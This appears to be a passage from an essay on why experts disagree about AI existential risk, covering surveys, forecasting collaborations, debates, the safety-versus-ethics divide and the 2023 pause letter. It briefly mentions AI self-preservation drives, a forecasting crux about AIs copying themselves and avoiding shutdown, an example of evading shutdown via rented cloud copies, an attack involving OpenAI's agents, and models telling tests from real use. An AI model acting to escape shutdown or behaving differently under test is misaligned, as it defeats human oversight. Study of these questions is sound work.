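This largely answers the suspicion about who replied, but not Dietterich's objection to the questions. It also creates a problem, because a 5% estimate from someone who has barely thought about the subject is hardly an expert judgement. Grace thinks the numbers are useful because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the survey shows that this is false. She doesn't claim that the numbers are reliable forecasts.

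The survey's results show how much wording matters. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If wording can move a forecast by 69 years, politicians shouldn't rely heavily on the difference between a 5% risk and a 10% one.

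### Two clusters of belief

Asking experts for their reasons may reveal more than asking them for percentages. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Ten or fewer were AI safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

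| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
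| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could switch them off and that others exaggerated the risks. Field contrasts this "AI as controllable tool" view with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, in which advanced systems will try to preserve themselves and researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many of these correlations are modest, so plenty of respondents probably hold a mixture of the two views.

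The groups disagreed much more about whether people can always turn off a misbehaving system than about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. The comparison is shaky because it includes so few safety researchers, but it suggests that the main disagreement is about human control. Hinton and LeCun disagreed in a similar way over the attack on Hugging Face.

Respondents also agreed more than the public quarrel suggests. Three-quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk, and few thought safety work was a waste of time, so a research programme could win support from people in both clusters. Respondents were much more divided on when to build AI that outperforms humans, and their views on this correlated with how serious they thought the risk was. A pause would therefore divide the same people.

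### Ignorance or lack of interest

Field also tested whether respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. One term was instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same sub-goals. A machine built to cure cancer and a machine built to win at chess would both do better if nobody switched them off. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which its own detailed results contradict.)

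The people least familiar with such terms were also the least worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likewise lists "Ignorant of Literature" among his types of sceptic. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since a scientist who thinks a subject is empty has no reason to learn its terms. Safety researchers need the terms for their work, and they probably chose that work because they were worried.

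The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity go with only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, which is much of what instrumental convergence means, though most respondents didn't know the phrase. Similarly, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", a standard term in machine-learning theory for choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, but nobody concludes from this that they don't understand machine learning.

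If ignorance were the cause, learning the arguments should make people more worried. Field tested this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose piece vividly described what the near future might hold. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and respondents reacted similarly to the four texts.

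The experiment was too small to prove that arguments don't work. Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per text. Because their answers varied so much, a comparison of two texts had a good chance of detecting only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which is far more than anyone should expect from a few pages. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a small effect.

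### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

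At the start of the debate, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate itself caused little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, a powerful model.

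Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so these sceptics were sceptical despite knowing the case for concern. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

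The choice of participants limits what this shows about AI experts. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, usually over a few years. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. The project therefore compared generalist forecasters with worried specialists more than it compared two groups of AI scientists.

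Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. The crux that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

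Simple arithmetic explains part of why a good question can do so little. Someone's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold once they know the answer:

estimate now = P(yes) × (estimate if yes) + P(no) × (estimate if no)

The institute illustrated a fairly informative crux with a worried person whose estimate is 25%. There is a 20% chance that the answer is "yes", which would cut the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it is "no", which would raise it to 29.7% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). The answer would probably make this person slightly more worried, although a "yes" would greatly reassure them.

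The question about METR is still open, because its deadline is 2030. The attack on Hugging Face covers part of the question, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down. The wording also leaves room for argument, so the two sides may well end up disputing whether the answer is yes. For example, a system could avoid shutdown by renting space for spare copies from several cloud companies, which is far easier than taking over guarded computing clusters.

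METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI began to automate AI research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly survey of experts and the public, which should let researchers compare predictions with events. Question wording is a problem here too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points to an earlier survey by the institute in which a change of wording altered estimates of existential risk 750,000-fold, far more than the roughly 170-fold gap between 20% and 0.12%. The 22 participants behind those two figures had weeks to think about their estimates, so wording probably swayed them less, but the 0.12% figure still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

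A gap this size matters for only some proposals under the earlier rule, which weighs a measure's cost against the losses it should prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost just one year of world output, roughly $100 trillion, and a measure removes a tenth of the risk. A $1 billion testing law is then worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%, which the sceptics' 0.12% easily exceeds. A $1 trillion pause needs a probability above 10%, so the worried group should support it and the sceptics should oppose it. The costs are invented, and a sceptic may doubt that a law would remove a tenth of the risk. But one of the sceptics in the project argued that a small chance of mass death and a 25% chance called for the same policies.

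### Debates before an audience

On 22 June 2023, at the Munk Debates in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and most still did afterwards. But support had fallen by three or four percentage points, so LeCun and Mitchell won, because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes.

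A vote like this measures how one audience responded to particular speakers. It also reduces a range of opinions to yes or no. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could honestly vote either way, and might change sides after deciding that "threat" was too strong a word, without changing the estimate. The net change doesn't show how many people switched, since a fall of three points could mean that 3% of the audience switched or that 20% switched one way and 17% the other. The motion also proposed no measure, so even a landslide wouldn't have shown what a government should do.

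At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gave a short talk and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. The organisers surveyed people before and after the event and matched each person's answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI among 89 people rose from 50% to 70%.

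The argument left most answers unchanged, with 54 of the 89 people answering the same way both times. The mean rose by only 6 points. People chose from broad ranges such as 40–60%, so a few changes could push the median up a whole step. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results.

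Argument seems to sway people who are new to the question much more than people who have already taken a side. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the results from the eight-week collaboration. Most legislators are new to the question, so a public debate could affect a legislative vote without bringing the scientists any closer to agreement.

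### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also tried to get expert advice that doesn't depend on which scientist they happen to hear. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, they backed a shared assessment of the evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report. Around a hundred experts contribute to it. Some thirty countries and several international bodies nominate a panel that comments on drafts, but the independent writers decide what goes in.

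The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts find it implausible that humans will lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. This tells readers that the field is divided, which a senator who had heard only Hinton or only LeCun might not know. The report doesn't say which view is right or how many experts hold each one.

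The second edition came out in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. It found that AI abilities were still improving quickly but unevenly, and that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes safety tests less trustworthy. It also described a dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act before the evidence is clear, but may act too late if they wait.

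The report still relies partly on individual authority, because Bengio chairs it and leads its writers. His reputation probably helped to recruit contributors and get governments to read the result, but it also makes the report easier to attack for anyone who dislikes its conclusions. A chair with no public position would be less open to attack, though few scientists of his standing have stayed out of the argument.

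Governments use the report, at least as a reference. Organisers of later summits treated it as background, and California's expert report of 2025 drew on its classification of risks. Tracing a particular law to it is much harder, partly because it deliberately recommends no policies. An official can cite its account of unreliable safety tests to support compulsory outside evaluation, while an opponent can cite it to argue that the tests aren't yet good enough to write into law.

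## Fieldwork and citation maps of the AI safety and AI ethics communities

AI researchers learn which risks to worry about from teachers, colleagues, funders and online forums, but surveys treat researchers as separate individuals. Some social scientists have studied how one such network, the AI safety community, turns newcomers into recognised experts. Other researchers have used publication records to measure how separate that community is from the AI ethics community, whose members concentrate on harms such as biased decisions.

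### How the safety community produces experts

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was paying for work on AI safety through a charity, the FTX Future Fund. The researcher Shazeda Ahmed already knew of a tightly knit group at the edge of the field who feared advanced AI. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what the money would do for the group.

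Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. According to CITP, a Princeton research centre, the team studied four activities: building a community through career advice and web forums, forecasting AI, doing safety research, and running prize competitions.

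Forums and career advice bring people into the AI safety community. A student may read about the risk of extinction from AI on a forum, get advice on which job would reduce it, and join an AI company while still posting there. Other members decide who has status on the forum. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a site for specialists, researchers must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A professional job in the field isn't enough, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

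Forecasting expresses worry as numbers that outsiders can repeat. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of AI causing catastrophe. The safety community had made this question popular, and it had now reached the Senate, though it was not itself a proposal.

The Future Fund offered prizes for changing its own forecasts, including one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The fund estimated a 15% chance that, if someone built AGI by 2070, people would lose control of it and humanity would die out or drastically curtail its future. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* promised $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%. Sceptics could win as much as pessimists, but both had to argue in the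 fund's terms, so someone who thought AGI too vague an idea to forecast had little to enter.

The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but other donors continued to support the community. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, by Transformer's count. Donors close to effective altruism also pay for much of the training of new researchers. This system resembles Latour and Woolgar's cycle of credit, except that forum posts replace some of the journal papers.

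Ahmed told Hendrix that the community's influence on the media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective". Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing her study, said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. These fellowships give the community access to legislators, but access alone isn't evidence of influence on any law.

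### The charge of insularity

Ahmed and colleagues also describe the community as insular. In the interview with Hendrix, Ahmed added that some forum users advise each other not to mention their links to effective altruism. A philosopher had asked her whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers paid by tobacco companies do, and she said she had seen the opposite.

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how close the connections are. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from funders linked to effective altruism, according to Transformer. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and later led safety work at the US government's AI standards centre. A senator who hears the same warning from a company, a tester and an official may therefore be hearing from one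 network rather than three independent witnesses, though these ties don't show that METR's tests are biased.

Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and tells its readers so, which is at least one exception to Ahmed's complaint.

Safety researchers defend publishing outside peer-reviewed venues mainly on grounds of speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that such a delay in frontier AI is equivalent to about three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also has faults, since overworked reviewers sometimes hand papers to chatbots. Some researchers give less flattering reasons. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked those outside universities why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues, they said that everyone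 they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

Speed is a good reason to publish without waiting for a journal, but someone still has to catch the mistakes. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Because the sample was so small, about a quarter of alignment papers could still have such checks. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, where independent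 checks may be nearly as rare.

Ahmed and colleagues' study has a similar gap, because they set out to describe one community and didn't examine AI ethics in the same depth. The community's critics are also close-knit. Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that contributors to their issue reviewed one another's work, and that the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere. They blamed the difficulty on earlier reviewers who had discouraged authors from writing about power. Safety researchers could make a similar complaint, since most academics dismissed alignment as fringe until quite recently.

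The safety community has opened up in some ways. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others began to pay for the work. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But the range of views may not widen, because new government institutes need people who know how to test models and may well hire them from the old network. The *Genealogy* also finds that attention and money are concentrating around a few names, even as people start more organisations.

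### Counting co-authors

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers with only safety terms as pure safety (2,874), those with only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609, or 9.5%).

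Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-author ties that join two people from the same group. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat work on safety, and Dev, Eve and Fay on ethics. Ann, Bob and Cat have all written papers with one another. Eve has written with Dev and with Fay, and Cat has written with Dev. That makes six ties:

- all ties: 5 of 6 are within a group (83%)
- ties involving a safety researcher: 3 of 4 are within the group (75%)
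- ties involving an ethics researcher: 2 of 3 are within the group (67%)

The overall figure is the highest because the tie between Cat and Dev counts once in the total but once in each group's figure. If the six had picked partners at random, about 40% of ties would fall within a group, since 6 of the 15 possible pairs do.

The real figures are very close to these. Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. With two large groups of similar size, chance alone would give about 50%.

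In the example, safety researchers can reach ethics researchers only through Cat and Dev. To look for such go-betweens, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% appeared in 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people.

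Their own checks make this concentration less striking. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Prolific authors connect almost everybody in AI research, so most of the concentration has little to do with the divide.

We also learn little from the 83.1% about people in the middle. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. The three homophily figures are arithmetically consistent only if there are just two groups, so the calculation must have either excluded these mixed authors or assigned them to one side. A single stray keyword makes an author mixed, so many of them probably don't really connect the two communities, but some must.

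Another of the study's measures suggests a more moderate gap. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. Neither measure covers blog posts and preprints, where much safety work appears, or shows whether researchers read papers by people they don't write with.

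In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than those who study society or governance. Yet the groups largely agreed on how serious several risks were, and they gave high ratings to both human extinction and biased decisions.

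People who attend a conference like that are probably friendlier to the other side than most. Even so, one interviewee complained that the safety groups "have money and presence", and another said that the bridging "didn't quite work this year". Research costs also keep people apart. One interviewee had to drop a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000, while another put computational work at under $1,000 a paper. This gives young researchers who need results quickly a reason to choose computational work.

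### Who belongs in AI safety

The pause letter of March 2023 made the divide public. Many people in AI policy criticised the letter, and *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as a sign of an "identity-based conflict" between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sort the ways of handling this conflict into four:

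- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side, for instance by accusing its founders of bad intentions.
- Disengagement means refusing to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing a conference but sitting on separate panels.
- Critical bridging means working out exactly where the two sides disagree and cooperating on the rest.

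Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, but they prefer bridging the two communities. To find common ground, they compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm already done, and safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. Concerns about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance appeared in both. A law requiring outside tests could appeal to researchers in both fields.

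The comparison doesn't show that bridging works better than confrontation, because it counts topics and doesn't measure the results of either approach. The selection of papers also followed the existing divide between the two communities. All the ethics papers came from two ethics conferences, while most of the safety papers came from a list of safety organisations and individual researchers.

In a 2025 review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also engaged in boundary-work, but to include more people in AI safety. They argued that AI safety need not mean existential risk, since much safety research deals with practical faults in present systems, such as models that a small change in the input can fool. Equating the two may exclude researchers who work on other dangers and turn people who doubt the forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general.

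Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. A study of racial bias in hiring software would qualify. They find the definition appealing but at odds with how many safety researchers and organisations talk.

How safety is defined affects who can testify as a safety expert. Timnit Gebru is an outsider who attacks the field if safety means preventing extinction, but one of its best-known researchers if it means preventing harm from AI. Under the broader definition, however, a company could advertise a fairness audit as safety work and skip the tests for dangerous capabilities.

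Some groups fit neither camp. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus.

### Disputes that affected people care about

Between 2021 and 2023, the sociologist Noortje Marres and her colleagues mapped AI disputes by asking experts on AI and society in Britain, France, Germany and Canada to name the most important controversies of the previous decade, including overlooked ones. They did not start from safety or ethics. British experts mentioned facial recognition most often, according to the University of Warwick's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023). They also named corporate research culture, biased data and, in one case, a person, Timnit Gebru.

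In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) found two patterns in the answers from the four countries. They call disputes over a particular use of AI in a particular setting, such as image recognition in a workplace, "deep" because each had lasting links to specific topics. They call disputes over generative AI such as ChatGPT "wide" because these touched on many topics, but only thinly. Deep disputes tend to involve organised groups with a definite stake. Wide ones involve the general public, which makes it harder to say whom a decision-maker should answer to.

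*The Shape-Shifter* describes the method used at a workshop in March 2023, where about 35 British experts assessed five disputes by modelling who took part, who had power and how solvable the problem was in cardboard and plasticine. One was a deep dispute that arose when Britain's National Health Service (NHS) shared patient data with DeepMind. It was the only one of the five that had drawn many policymakers, lawyers and doctors into the discussion on Twitter. Patients later got involved in the wider question of NHS contracts with technology companies, and a regulator ruled that the NHS was at fault. Another dispute, over whether machine learning could lead to AGI, had gone on for years, mostly among experts, and nobody had ruled on it.

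The contrast fits the researchers' view that deep disputes are easier to govern, but the NHS case was also easier because the regulator could enforce existing data-sharing rules that the parties hadn't followed.

Marres and her fellow editors of a journal issue on AI controversies warn that a public controversy can conceal the tensions behind it and limit who takes part, according to Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025). Suchman (2023) writes in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* that people who argue about AI tend to assume it is one thing. Yet a dispute between Hinton and LeCun over whether AI will kill everyone hardly seems to be about the same subject as a camera that misidentifies schoolchildren.

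The evidence for this warning comes mostly from experts on AI and society, who describe the people affected but don't speak for them. These experts had also been asked to look for overlooked problems, so they were likely to find some. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* disputes the whole approach, treating public engagement with AI less as a controversy over technology than as a political conflict displaced onto technology.

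Munk, Jacomy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond artificial intelligence controversies*, found that scientific papers rarely describe algorithms as a cause of problems, and that those that do typically offer other algorithms as the solution. Coverage of AI that quoted more ordinary scientists would therefore probably be less sensational, but it might leave out even more of the conflict.

### The risk of studying only famous people

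Anyone who studies AI policy through Hinton, LeCun and Amodei may make the mistake Marres and her colleagues warn about. Facial recognition came top of the British list, and a rule on its use in schools could pass or fail without any Turing laureate commenting on it. A researcher who looked only at proposals that famous people dispute would miss such rules.

The focus is easier to defend for measures against extinction. Those measures would protect everyone, so there is no smaller group with a special stake, like the NHS's patients, that could organise and demand a say in decisions. Famous scientists partly fill that role, though nobody chose them for it.

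A dispute around a well-known person can also draw attention to problems that others had ignored. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The University of Warwick reports that the experts at the London workshop thought this controversy had done more than the other four to expose the environmental cost of such models, the secrecy about their data and the marginalisation of women in AI research. They also thought it might have made big technology companies less willing to support work on ethics.

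Researchers can avoid overestimating the influence of famous scientists by starting from a bill instead of a person. They would list everyone who asked for a change to the bill, including unions, patients' groups and small companies, and then check whose changes reached the final text. If the famous scientists' requests fared no better than the rest, their fame probably made little difference to the wording, however much of the press coverage they got.

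## Open letters from 2015 to 2025

Campaigners often collect signatures for safety proposals they want officials or companies to adopt. An open letter looks like a measure of expert agreement because hundreds or thousands of people sign the same text, but its accuracy depends on what they thought they were signing.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter was easy to sign because it asked nobody to give anything up, and Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis and Musk all signed. Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. The proposal was carried out within six months because a single donor could fund it. The signatures may have had little to do with this, since Musk had been at the conference in Puerto Rico where the letter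 took shape and could have decided to give before anyone else signed.

### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause would cost companies money, and it had to be public, verifiable and include every key developer. Under the proposal, governments would impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. The letter also proposed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

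The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. The other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Within days the signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors.

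Hinton and LeCun did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and neither did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to do most of the pausing. An Anthropic spokesman told Fortune (2023) it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, but did not commit the company to anything. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented at the time.

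### Why people signed

*Why They're Worried* (2023) is a class paper by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, who asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early ones at MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, while others answered through online forms.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong measure. A large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about, although people debating it in public tended to assume that every signatory agreed with the whole text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

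The signatories mostly wanted to get attention, though from different people. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. James Koppel, a software researcher who did fear extinction, hoped to persuade even one more person to take the risk seriously. Others worried more about false information, lost jobs, the power of a few companies, or the low-paid workers who label data for AI. They all believed that development was moving too fast and shouldn't be left to the market alone.

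Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed took part, and MIT was probably overrepresented. The interviewees also approved how the paper represented them, which may have removed some embarrassing remarks. Struckman and Kupiec rarely say exactly how many people held each view, and even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The paper is therefore not a sound basis for estimating what share of all signatories feared extinction. It is still good evidence that a signature needn't mean agreement, because showing that takes only a few eminent people who signed a text they mostly rejected.

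People who sign the same open letter may hold different views, which a list of their names doesn't show. Suppose 100 experts sign a letter. All of them want regulation, 40 want a pause and 30 fear that people will lose control of AI. A newspaper then reports that all 100 want a pause because they fear losing control. That could be true of anywhere from none to 30 of them, depending on how many of those who fear losing control also want a pause.

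A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people were asked to sign. Grace's survey team knew how many people it had invited, and respondents who thought the risk was zero could say so. The institute approached hundreds of researchers and executives weeks before publication, but people who disagreed with the letter didn't appear on it.

The number of names on the pause letter is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 within two months, while the institute's page now lists 31,810. Later checks of the signatures may explain part of the difference. Early lists included LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute blamed a leak that let people add false names before the letter was ready for publication.

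### Critics of the pause

The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper over which Timnit Gebru had left Google. Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

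Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. In a passage Axbom (2023) quotes, they argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

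Some criticism concerned who was behind the letter. Gebru and her co-authors called the institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great weight to the far future, and associated it with dreams of colonising space. Reporters pointed out that Musk's foundation was a major donor. According to PC Gamer, it gave about €3.5 million in 2021, the largest donation the institute listed.

The Future of Life Institute answered that it took discrimination, misinformation and other present harms seriously, had supported rules against them such as the European Union's AI Act, and saw no need to choose between the two kinds of risk. It suggested defining "more powerful" by a limit on the computation used in training. It admitted that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at most tasks, but thought the consequences would be too serious to ignore.

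The letter's first two questions to the reader were about propaganda and jobs, so the claim that it ignored present harms is overstated. The critics had a stronger case against the proposed pause, which applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Every AI system already hurting people could have stayed in use, so someone concerned mainly about those systems had little reason to want a pause, even if the institute sincerely worried about present harms too.

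Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. His colleague Nate Soares also thought the letter too weak but signed because it was a step in the right direction, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The list of signatories therefore shows Soares as a supporter but doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky's refusal from that of LeCun, who thought there was no reason to pause.

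Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky that the pause would hardly slow anything down. He thought at most four organisations could train a stronger model within six months, and they could keep collecting data and improving their existing models during the pause. But he supported the letter because a short pause would show that rival companies can coordinate, which they might need to do later when the danger was greater. His main complaints were that the letter mixed up worries about jobs and propaganda with the fear of losing control, and that it demanded so much confidence in a new system's benefits that it came close to a permanent ban.

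LeCun discussed the letter online with Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Both rejected its premise that AI was becoming dangerously powerful. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and recalled that the Ottoman Empire suppressed the printing press and fell behind in science. He thought it was too early to work on making human-level AI safe because nobody knew how to build it, and compared this to designing seat belts for a car that doesn't exist.

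Ng's objections were more practical. He said that a pause would delay tools that help people in education and health care, that competing companies and countries wouldn't keep to it, and that a law forcing them to would be "terrible innovation policy". He preferred more safety research, transparency and auditing. He also rejected the institute's comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, arguing that a government can order a company to shut down its servers but can't recall a virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

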